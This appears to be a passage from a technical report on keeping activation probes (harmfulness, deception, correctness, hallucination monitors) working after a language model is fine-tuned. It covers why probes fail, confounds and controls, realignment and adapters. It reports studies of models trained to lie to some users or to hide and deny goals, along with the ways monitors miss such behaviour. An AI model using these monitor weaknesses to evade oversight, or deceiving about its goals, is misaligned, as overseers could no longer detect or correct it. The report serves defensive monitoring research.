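The larger model had the signal early in training but lost it while its predictions were still improving. It ended up predicting text better than the smaller model, which kept the signal. A probe can therefore stop working even when the model's performance improves.

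The table also shows how much the result depends on when in training the model is measured. At step 64,000 the larger model had recovered to 0.214, so if training had stopped there, Carmichael would have counted it as healthy. The small error bars in the study come from refitting the probe, not from training the model again, so they don't capture these swings. All three models with 24 layers and 16 heads finished near 0.10, which makes an accident less likely. But no other Pythia size has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell which of the two matters. It is also unknown why one model recovered and the other did not.

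Comparisons between model families are weaker evidence still. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.263 and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.091. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width, yet they scored 0.313 and 0.093. The families also differ in training data and methods, so these comparisons show that the signal varies but not why.

The target, a token's loss, is also very narrow and does not measure harmfulness or dishonesty. On questions where a model confidently repeated a common falsehood, Carmichael's probes scored an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57. Llama 3.1 8B has almost none of this signal, yet Shire and Kim's probes ranked harmful prompts well on it, so a model can lose one kind of information and keep another. The practical gain from this signal is small. When the GPT-2 probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of tokens, the probe caught 14.9% of all errors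 that the monitor missed, measured as a share of all errors, compared with 13.0% for random flagging.

Instruction tuning barely weakened the signal, which is the most reassuring result for someone adding a probe after fine-tuning. Among seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the largest fall was 0.009, and the signal in the smallest Qwen model rose from 0.215 to 0.312. The losses Carmichael documents happened during pretraining, but they show that a signal can disappear in training. This is one reason to consider methods, such as auxiliary heads, that train a model to keep the signal readable.

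Two of Carmichael's checks show that a refitted probe can easily miss information that is present if it has too little training data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, observability stayed near 0.15 with up to 450 training tokens per activation entry, then rose to 0.215 with 600 and 0.248 with 1,000. Repeated fits on too little data agreed closely, so agreement between fits does not prove that the data were sufficient.

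The second check is whether the fitting data are good enough. On web text, a probe fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's activations from Wikipedia articles scored 0.191, while a probe fitted on the web text itself scored −0.029. The information was linearly readable, but the second probe probably missed it because its training labels were noisy. A developer should therefore try more and cleaner labels before moving to the third monitoring level.

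### High scores for the wrong reason

A refitted probe can also score well without detecting the intended property. An AUROC of 0.99 shows only that the probe can separate two sets of activations, and it can do that using any consistent difference between them, including those that fine-tuning adds.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models fine-tuned on narrow themes, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions. When they added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to this evidence identified the broad theme more than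 twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

A probe can easily detect such a trace instead of the intended signal. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant vector $c$ to every activation, and a developer takes positive examples from the fine-tuned model and negative ones from the original. A probe with weights $w = c$ then scores any text $c \cdot c$ higher in the fine-tuned model than in the original. If that shift is large compared with the ordinary spread of scores, the AUROC will be almost perfect.

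*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports a direction that may have had this problem. It separated a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model from its original with an AUROC of 1.0. When tested as an advance warning of harmful behaviour, it crossed its threshold in none of 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text and none of 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn.

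Their results on Llama-3.1-8B show a different confusion. When they gave the model the opening of an unsafe answer, probes on the last token identified the subject area of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes fitted on one subject area gave no improvement on another in five out of six tests. The probes had mostly detected the subject area, which partly predicted the behaviour in the fitting data.

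A probe that reads only one position may fail because it reads too early, before the model has computed what it will do, so these failures don't show that activations never predict behaviour. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* describes probes that score every token while a model reasons. The pattern of scores over the whole reasoning process separated future behaviours better than any single score did.

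A probe can also follow the answer the task calls for instead of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered every rival falsely.

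A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, at the model's last layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that training taught the model to hide the truth. The true bit and the required answer are always identical with allies, so the first probe's fitting data can't determine which of them it follows. Because they are always opposite with rivals, a probe that follows the required answer perfectly will score zero there as a truth probe, even if the truth is fully readable.

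The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the mixed data may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. When an instructed version of the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe's accuracy was still at chance at layer 16 and improved only in deeper layers. Success at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked something out.

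Jayabahu also found a case where refitting made a probe look much worse. Llama-3.1-8B played the game under different system prompts, with its weights unchanged. Across 14 prompts, probes refitted on each prompt's ally conversations scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe fitted on a reference prompt scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but on rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the original scored 0.986. The second monitoring level can therefore give a worse result than the first, and a developer who reported only the refitted score would have blamed a change in the model.

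Correctness probes have a similar weakness. A model asked to check its own answers usually accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected exceptions from four models, using questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu then fitted directions to separate correct from incorrect answers on one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model had accepted above right answers that it had rejected. This shows that a correctness probe may fail when a model confidently accepts its own mistake, which is when a monitor is most needed. The result does not show how often correctness and the model's judgement conflict in ordinary use, because Lu kept only cases where that judgement was confident.

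What a probe detects can depend on the examples used to fit it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model factual statements under pairs of prompts, such as "pretend you are an honest person" and the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, against 2.7% for the choice of layer. On one test of lying under pressure, the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, and a pair written about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697.

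Natarajan and colleagues picked the better pair after seeing the test results, so 0.697 is optimistic. But probes fitted directly on each kind of deception scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets, so in most cases the model had a usable signal despite the poor transfer. Natarajan and colleagues also note that earlier probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play as deception.

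### Controls

Each of these errors is fairly simple to check for. A developer should run these checks on the refitted probe before deciding whether a signal has moved or is missing, because the second level is uninformative if the probe fits badly.

- Take positive and negative examples from the same fine-tuned model, with the same system prompt. This removes any constant trace of the fine-tuning. The probe should also stay quiet on unrelated text, and mixing such text into the fine-tuning data removes most of the trace at its source, although it sometimes weakens what the model learns.
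- Keep whole subject areas out of the fitting data, and compare accuracy with always guessing the more common outcome. This would have exposed the Llama probes that read the situation. Pairs of prompts that share a setting but lead to different behaviour are a stricter test. If two prompts are identical up to a certain token, so are the activations up to that point, and no probe can tell them apart any earlier.
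- Include cases where the property disagrees with whatever usually accompanies it, and report their scores separately. For Jayabahu's probe, these are conversations with rivals, and for Lu's, correct answers that the model rejects. For a deception probe, they include honest fiction and role-play. This control requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model misbehaving yet.
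- Report the original and refitted probes side by side, on the same test examples. A large gap on an unchanged model, as in Jayabahu's prompt experiment, points to the fitting data. The original probe isn't always the better guide, though. When Jayabahu moved a probe from the game with a stated bit to the one with an inferred bit, it fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000.
- Compare the probe with cheaper signals, such as the model's confidence or its answer when asked whether it told the truth. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports such a comparison on eight models trained to have hidden goals and deny them. Probes fitted only on false statements about a supplied context detected these denials with a median AUROC of 0.908. Asking the models for a self-report did just as well, at 0.913.
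- Check that the property is really present in the examples labelled positive. In one case in *Telling FIBS*, the probe did not flag a model's denials of its hidden goal until the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, after which it reached 0.93. The researchers found evidence that, without the example, the model did not represent itself as having the goal. Its denial was false, but it may not have been a lie, so the probe had no dishonesty to detect.

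## Refitting or realigning a probe without changing the model

If the property is still readable in the fine-tuned model, the developer can repair the probe without changing the model's weights. The easiest repair is to set a new threshold. If that is not enough, the developer can realign the activations without labels, correct the probe with a few labels, or refit it completely.

### Resetting the threshold

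A new threshold is enough when the probe still scores harmful texts above benign ones. In the earlier example of a uniform shift, harmful text scored −0.5 after fine-tuning and benign text scored −2.5. Moving the threshold from 0 to −1.5 restores the probe's perfect accuracy.

With real data, the developer runs benign texts through the fine-tuned model and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. The sample must be fairly large, because only about 10 out of 1,000 texts lie above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. With 10,000 texts, the typical error falls to about 0.1 percentage points. The developer can use unlabelled traffic instead of benign texts if harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, harmful requests make up at most a tenth of the top 1% of scores.

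The developer should then check the threshold on a different kind of data. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold using ordinary non-coding requests, then measured false alarms on coding requests. Measuring recall still requires labelled harmful examples.

### Realigning without labels

Realignment can also repair the ranking, which a new threshold can't. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models and saves both activations for each text, at the layer and token position that the probe reads. Linear regression then finds the matrix $A$ and vector $c$ that best predict the old activation from the new one:

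$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + c.$$

The best $A$ and $c$ minimise the sum of squared errors over all the texts, $\sum_i \lVert h_{\text{old},i} - A\,h_{\text{new},i} - c \rVert^2$. The original probe then takes $A\,h_{\text{new}} + c$ as input instead of the raw activation.

In the earlier rotation example, fine-tuning moved harmful text from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$ and left benign text at $(0,0)$. The map $(x,y) \to (y,-x)$ sends $(0,2)$ back to $(2,0)$ and keeps $(0,0)$ where it is. With this map, the original probe, $s = h_1 - 1$, again scores harmful text $+1$ and benign text $-1$.

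For a linear probe, the developer can build the map into the probe itself:

$$w \cdot (A h_{\text{new}} + c) + b = (A^{\top} w)\cdot h_{\text{new}} + (w \cdot c + b).$$

The right-hand side is also a linear probe, with new weights and a new offset, so monitoring takes no more computation than before. In the rotation example, it is $h_2 - 1$, the same probe that refitting would give.

With least squares, fitting the map and then applying $w$ gives the same result as predicting the original probe's scores directly from the new activations. Realignment therefore needs no labels, because the old scores take their place. For the same reason, the realigned probe repeats the original's mistakes, so if the original flagged fiction as deception, the realigned one will too.

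The number of texts matters more for wide models. In Qwen2.5-7B, predicting one entry of the old activation takes 3,585 coefficients, one for each entry of the new activation plus an offset. With fewer than 3,585 pairs of old and new activations, infinitely many maps fit the data perfectly, so the developer has to add a penalty on large coefficients to choose one.

### How well realignment works

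Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, 54 for each of the four monitored properties, covering three fine-tuning updates. Duan fitted a separate map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts kept separate from the test data. If realignment failed, Duan planned to try recalibrating the scores, then fitting a small classifier on a few labels, then full retraining. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70.

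In 105 cells the probe had not lost enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111.

The criterion was lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 could pass by recovering to only 0.71. But the recoveries Duan reports were well above this minimum. The privacy probes, 51 of which needed repair, had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC. Realignment brought them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before fine-tuning. The harmfulness probes, 27 of which needed repair, returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. The slight improvements are probably due to chance, as each test set had at most 300 prompts. The remaining repairs were to 24 high-stakes probes and 9 refusal probes.

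Duan also ran two controls to test whether any map of this kind would have done just as well. One matched each new activation with the old activation of a different text, and the other used a random rotation. Both made the probes perform much worse than leaving them unchanged, so the repair depends on pairing the activations correctly.

Realignment recovered roughly 92% to 102% of the AUROC that the privacy probes had lost. Duan recovered a median of 98% by refitting with labels, so labels seem to have added little, although the refitting check covered a different set of 42 cells.

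Realignment always sufficed, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well a few labels would work. Recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order could not have passed a test based on AUROC, which depends only on that order. The repair results are all AUROCs, so they don't show how much recall realignment restores. Across the full benchmark, the median privacy probe lost 14 percentage points of recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the median harmfulness probe lost 10 points at 1%. After realigning, a developer should set a new threshold and measure recall again.

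*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports successful realignment after much more severe drift, though in far smaller models. These had eight layers and 256-entry activations, and were trained from scratch on short stories generated from templates. In all three training runs, probes fitted at one point in training fell to near chance within another 1,500 steps. Probes also failed in all six transfers between models trained from different random starting points. An affine map (a matrix plus an offset) fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored the probes in all nine cases.

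That is about 27 pairs for every coefficient needed to predict one entry. The same ratio in Qwen2.5-7B would take almost 100,000 pairs. Duan's results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may need fewer pairs, perhaps because a rank-16 adapter changes the model less than 1,500 steps of full training do. Surprisingly, a linear map also worked between models that had never shared weights. But all these models learned the same few kinds of story, so large models trained on different data are probably harder to match.

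The map should be more general than a rotation, because a rotation cannot undo a change such as doubling one entry of every activation and halving another. In three of the experiment's nine cases, the best rotation recovered only about half of what was lost. Nearly full recovery needed a change of rank 16 to 64 that also stretched or skewed the space, while changes of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing.

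A map from the new activations to the old ones cannot recover a distinction that fine-tuning has erased. Suppose fine-tuning moves harmful text from $(2,0)$ and benign text from $(0,0)$ to the same point, $(1,1)$. The map must send $(1,1)$ to a single point, and the least-squares choice is the average of the two old positions, $(1,0)$. The original probe then scores every text 0. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* includes a real case of erasure, in models trained to make their activations easier to reconstruct from a written description. Newly fitted probes also lost accuracy, although the models predicted text as well as before.

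### What realignment needs

The developer needs access to both models, or at least saved activations from the old model and the texts that produced them. This is easy with a LoRA adapter that is still separate from the base weights, because switching the adapter off gives the old model. A company can't meet this requirement if it receives only the finished model from a supplier and can't get the earlier version or its saved activations.

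The texts need no labels, but some should contain harmful requests or something close to them. Otherwise, the activations may barely vary along the direction that the probe reads, leaving the regression little from which to learn how that direction moved. If the fine-tuned model uses a new system prompt, the developer should run the new model with that prompt and the old model with the prompt used to fit the probe, so that the map corrects for both changes. After any later round of fine-tuning, the developer needs to fit a new map.

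Realignment can't supply a probe for a property that first appeared during fine-tuning. Suppose a bank trains a model to apply an internal rule about which payments to escalate, and then wants to detect when the model is about to escalate one. The old model never learned the rule, so there is no original probe to realign. The map from new activations to old ones would also tend to remove the new information. If two payments had nearly the same activations in the old model and differ only in the new one, an accurate map gives nearly the same output for both. The bank has to label examples and fit a new probe on the fine-tuned model.

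### Refitting with few labels or many

A few labels can correct a probe that is nearly right. The developer starts from the realigned weights $w_0$ and minimises the usual logistic loss plus a penalty, $\lambda \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$. A large $\lambda$ keeps the probe close to $w_0$, so a few dozen examples can't distort it. This is useful when fine-tuning has changed what the developer wants to flag. For example, if a security company's model now helps authorised testers, the old probe may flag their requests, and a small set of labelled false alarms can be used to train it to distinguish them from requests it should still flag.

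A full refit repeats the original fitting procedure on the new model's activations. It usually needs more labels than other repairs, but the developer may already have them, since whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model. A developer who kept the original labelled prompts can run them through the fine-tuned model and fit a new probe within hours, without the old model. In that case refitting is simpler than realignment, and it doesn't copy the old probe's errors. Realignment makes more sense when the labelled data are gone, for instance because they contained private messages, or when the probe came from another company without its training data.

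Labels about a model's own answers don't carry over in the same way, because the fine-tuned model will answer the same questions differently. Someone has to judge the new answers for honesty or compliance.

Results from Kramár and colleagues suggest that changing a probe's design improves a refit more than trying many random starting points. For each type of probe, they trained from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical starting point. Changing from a linear probe averaged over all tokens to the best design lowered the error from 0.064 to 0.025.

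The probe's design also affects how much each refit costs. Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of attacks in long prompts when trained only on short ones. A variant trained on the same short prompts missed 3%. It computes the weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. With this variant, a company that updates its model often would avoid the cost of training on long prompts at each refit.

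### What users notice

These repairs leave the model's text unchanged, so users notice them only through what the system does with flagged exchanges. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A probe with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 800 of them and also flags 9,990 harmless exchanges. If the system blocks everything the probe flags, more than nine in ten blocked exchanges are harmless. If the developer then fine-tunes the model and keeps the old threshold, the false-alarm rate could rise. At 15%, the rate Shire and Kim measured in their worst case, the system would block about 150,000 harmless exchanges that the model would have answered well.

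A second, stronger classifier, as in the two-stage systems Anthropic tested, can prevent most of this harm. In the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, the second classifier would check only the 10,790 flagged exchanges, about 1% of the traffic. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the correct ones, the system would wrongly block about 500 exchanges and stop 720 harmful ones.

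A probe with a low average false-alarm rate can still flag too many legitimate requests to a specialised model. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of legitimate questions about cybersecurity. A company that fine-tuned a model for its security staff would therefore see nearly ten times as many blocked answers as the coding rate suggests. Its test of required behaviour should run the whole system, including the probe and its blocking rule, on the kinds of request the model was fine-tuned to handle.

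### Probes in deployed products

Kramár and colleagues developed probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in products. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same requests. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

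The probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks, but the probe missed more of the less obvious ones than Flash did. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 21%.

The best results came from a system that uses the probe's answer when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Anyone who refits or realigns the probe also has to reset the two score thresholds. If fine-tuning shifts the scores, the system may send far too many requests to Flash, the more expensive classifier, or use the probe's answer in cases that should go to Flash. The paper's main text doesn't describe how to refit the probes when Gemini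 itself changes.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten on probes that detect personal information in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents. The probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder rather than the raw activation. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Goodfire found that these probes transferred from synthetic training data to real messages much better than other probes did. The autoencoder probes performed about as well as language models prompted to do the same job, at far lower cost.

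If probes trained on synthetic data transferred well, refitting would be easier, because a developer could generate new labelled examples instead of collecting private messages. But a sparse autoencoder is also fitted on the earlier model's activations, so fine-tuning can put it out of date too. In Duan's benchmark, probes for personal information failed most often. Those were ordinary linear probes, so Goodfire's may hold up better, but a developer should recheck either kind of privacy probe after every fine-tuning.

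## Adding trainable monitoring weights to a fine-tuned model

A refitted linear probe may still miss too much, because it can only compute a weighted sum of a layer's activations. A developer can then add monitoring weights that do further processing. One option is a side branch that computes a score from the fine-tuned model's activations without affecting the text the model writes. Another is to train adapters together with the probe and leave them on while the model writes. This takes less compute to run than a side branch, but the adapters can change the text.

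### How a side branch works

The fine-tuned model processes a text up to some layer $k$, where the system copies the activations. The model's remaining layers turn the original activations into the next token, while the layers of a separate monitoring branch turn the copy into a score. Training adjusts only the branch, and nothing from the branch feeds back into the model, so the model generates the same text as before.

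The branch doesn't have to repeat the first $k$ layers, but it has to compute every later layer it uses. At each layer, a model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which later tokens use to draw information from that token. The model stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The branch's layers have different weights, so they produce different keys and values. Even if only layer $k+1$ differed, the layers above it would receive different input, so their cached vectors would be wrong too. The branch therefore needs its own cache for each of its layers, covering the whole conversation.

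Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and its cache takes about 1.8 gigabytes for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. A branch that replaces only the last layer adds about 66 megabytes to the cache. A branch that starts halfway up adds 0.9 gigabytes and increases computation by about half.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how many layers such a branch needs. They used the largest of a family of models related to Claude 3 Sonnet and trained each detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 from people who had obtained a harmful answer from a Claude model. The branch appended a fixed question about whether the dialogue was harmful and learned to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not".

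Retraining only the final layer detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier model that needs 25% of the main model's computation. This method needs about 4%, mostly to process the appended question. Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential, so these figures are illustrative. The best low-compute linear probe scores every token and takes the peak of a moving average. It needs about 0.1% of the main model's computation and performed between separate classifiers that need 2% and 9%. A probe averaged over all tokens did worse than even the smallest classifier, which needs 0.6%.

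Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining only the last one, so for this property there was no reason to use a longer branch that starts earlier. An earlier start might help with information that the late layers discard, but the experiment didn't test that.

The branches also had a much higher loss on held-out prompts from the training distribution than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test set. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger model's representations generalise better to unfamiliar attacks. A developer who compared the detectors only on synthetic validation data would probably have picked the wrong one.

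The test prompts came from people who were attacking other defences and knew nothing of these detectors. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later partly addressed this limitation by letting people attack one of Anthropic's two-stage systems, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one serious vulnerability. The probe passed 5.5% of ordinary traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of it for refusal.

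That system has no retrained layer. In earlier tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe reading all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Probes that read fewer layers let through more attacks, so a developer should try a probe on all layers before building a branch. A small nonlinear probe is another option that takes little compute. *Neural Probe–Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, with the language model left unchanged, such probes detect invented content better than linear ones.

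### Adapters that switch on only to monitor

A side branch can also consist of adapters on the model's own layers, which the system switches on for monitoring and off for writing. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperanca et al., 2024) introduced this design for phones, which have little room for a second model. Its adapters turn the chat model's features into a moderation score. The paper reports adding 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing guard models, with no loss of accuracy.

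*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a related method that uses rank-16 adapters on an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reports F1 scores for unsafe prompts of 84 to 89 out of 100 when the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, and 69 to 83 on the other two datasets. So adapters, like ordinary probes, can lose much of their accuracy on prompts unlike those used to train them.

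Adapters take little memory. In *Glance* (2026), a system for ranking search results, one nine-billion-parameter model switches between plain chat and two sets of adapters. The model takes nearly 15 gibibytes, and each set, with its output head, adds about 0.1. By comparison, a retrained copy of one full layer of Qwen2.5-7B would take nearly half a gigabyte. Switching back to chat took about 5 milliseconds, and in all 30 checks the chat text was identical to what the model produced when running alone.

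An ordinary adapter is an extreme case of a branch that starts early. It changes the keys and values of every token, so it can't use the cache that the model built during the conversation. It has to process the whole conversation again and store a second cache. The extra compute and memory are greatest for long conversations.

Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid the second pass by applying the adapter only from a short trigger sequence onwards. For a token at position $t$, the key is

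$$K_t = \begin{cases} x_t W^K & \text{before the trigger} \\ x_t (W^K + \Delta^K) & \text{from the trigger onwards,}\end{cases}$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input, $W^K$ the model's own weights and $\Delta^K$ the adapter's low-rank change. Queries and values work the same way. Everything before the trigger is exactly what the unadapted model computed, so the adapter can read the existing cache. After a 10,000-token conversation, it processes only the trigger and its own short answer. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds this sharing to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and lets the chat model reuse cache from the monitor too. This is useful when the monitor checks a prompt before the model answers.

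Greenewald and colleagues timed ordinary and activated adapters on seven models of up to 14 billion parameters. When the adapter wrote a 16-token verdict on the model's answer, the activated version was two to seven times faster with 250-token prompts, and more than 20 times faster with the longest prompts on most models. It was slightly less accurate. On unfamiliar datasets, an activated jailbreak detector caught 86.3% of attacks with 1.3% false alarms, compared with 89.8% and 1.1% for an ordinary adapter. This is probably because an ordinary adapter can change how the model processes the conversation, while an activated one has to use what the model has already stored.

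The cache must come from the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuning is stored as a separate LoRA adapter, the developer should merge it into the base model or make sure it is switched on before training the monitor. Otherwise, the monitor will be trained on the base model's activations but used on the fine-tuned model's.

A side branch guarantees identical text only if the system doesn't act on the branch's score while the model is writing. NVIDIA's *UniProbe*, a detector for models that describe images, scores each token as it appears, rejects the tokens it flags and has the model try again. NVIDIA reports that this slightly shifts the model's output distribution.

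### Adapters that stay on while the model writes

Leaving the adapters on avoids both the second pass and the second cache. The model computes each token once, and the probe scores it immediately. The training objective then has to limit how far the adapters change the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,p_{\text{adapted}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{ft}}$ is the next-token distribution of the fine-tuned model without the monitoring adapters, and $p_{\text{adapted}}$ is the distribution with them. At each step, the developer runs labelled examples through the adapted model to get the probe loss, and runs anchor texts through both models to get the divergence. Both terms update the adapters, but only the probe loss updates the probe. The fine-tuned weights stay fixed. A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the fine-tuned model's behaviour but limits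 how much the adapters can improve the signal.

The choice of reference model affects whether training preserves the fine-tuned behaviour. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to decline requests for legal advice. On such a request, the fine-tuned model begins with a refusal 90% of the time and the base model 10% of the time. New adapters normally start with no effect, so the adapted model also refuses 90% of the time. If we treat the opening as a choice between two tokens, the adapted model's divergence from the fine-tuned model is zero, and the anchor penalises any change. Its divergence from the base model is 1.76. Lowering the refusal rate to 50% would cut that penalty to 0.37, so training with the base model as the reference would start to undo the fine-tuning from the first step, even if the probe gained nothing.

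This mistake is easy to make. To save memory, developers often compute the reference distribution by switching the adapters off. If the company's fine-tuning is also an unmerged adapter, switching off every adapter gives the base model, so only the monitoring adapters should be off.

The anchor also protects behaviour only on the kinds of prompt used to compute it. The adapters apply the same weights to every input, and the objective does not penalise changes on prompts outside the anchor set. Libon and colleagues compute their anchor on benign exchanges, which lets training change the model's answers to harmful requests, as they intend. For monitoring, the same choice could be a serious error, because a harmfulness probe is trained on harmful prompts, which are the ones the model refuses. Without such prompts in the anchor set, the refusals would be unprotected where the probe loss has the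 strongest effect. The anchor set should include the prompts that trigger the required behaviour, with the system prompt used in deployment and the fine-tuned model's own answers.

### Detecting invented names and dates

The best evidence for this design comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model writes a long answer. They had models answer questions that call for many facts, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each entity in the answers as supported or not. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer. The labels were noisy; in a test with planted errors, the pipeline caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities.

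The probe is linear and sits about 95% of the way up the model, with LoRA adapters in every layer below it. An invented date may be wrong only in its last digits, so training gradually shifts from using the score of every token in an entity to using only the highest score. At least one token must score high if the entity is invented, and all must score low if it is real.

Compared with a plain linear probe, adding adapters on Llama-3.1-8B raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894 and recall at a 10% false-alarm rate from 59% to 68%. On Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC rose from 0.867 to 0.905. Three other models, each with only 2,000 labelled answers, gained 0.04 to 0.06. The improvement also held on medical questions, which were not in the training data. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B's AUROC rose by only 0.01 and its recall fell, so the adapters don't always help on a different task.

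Obeso and colleagues write the objective as $(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to $\beta = 1$. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ they tried both a KL anchor and an ordinary language-modelling loss, which rewards the model for predicting the training text. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the divergence on the original model's answers to 750 general chat prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's.

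| Configuration | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no second term | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Language-modelling loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Language-modelling loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| KL anchor, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
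| KL anchor, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Without a second loss term, the adapters made the model's answers considerably worse. Adding a KL anchor at λ = 0.5 cut the divergence by about 96%, and the probe kept nine-tenths of its gain. A weaker anchor, at λ = 0.01, halved the divergence but did not restore the win rate. The language-modelling loss at λ = 0.5 gave the best MMLU score but 13 times the divergence of the KL anchor, so a good benchmark score again did not mean that the outputs were unchanged.

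The win rate of 52.8% doesn't show that the model improved. At λ = 0.9999, where the anchor is almost the whole objective, the win rate was 46.3%. The quoted margins of about two points come only from resampling the comparisons, and probably understate how much results vary between training runs.

A divergence of 0.005 also doesn't guarantee that a particular behaviour survived, so a developer who needs the model to refuse has to count refusals. In the legal-advice example, if the adapters halve the chance of opening with a refusal, from 90% to 45%, the divergence at that first token is 0.45. If the rest of a 200-token answer is unchanged, the average over the answer is only 0.002, less than half the figure for the well-anchored adapters.

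Some of the changes that Obeso and colleagues noticed were welcome. With very weak regularisation and a probe on the last layer, models sometimes became more cautious. One model cited studies on collagen for arthritis, then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. That may be better than inventing references, but nobody had asked for it, and a company that needs answers in a fixed format could not use such a response.

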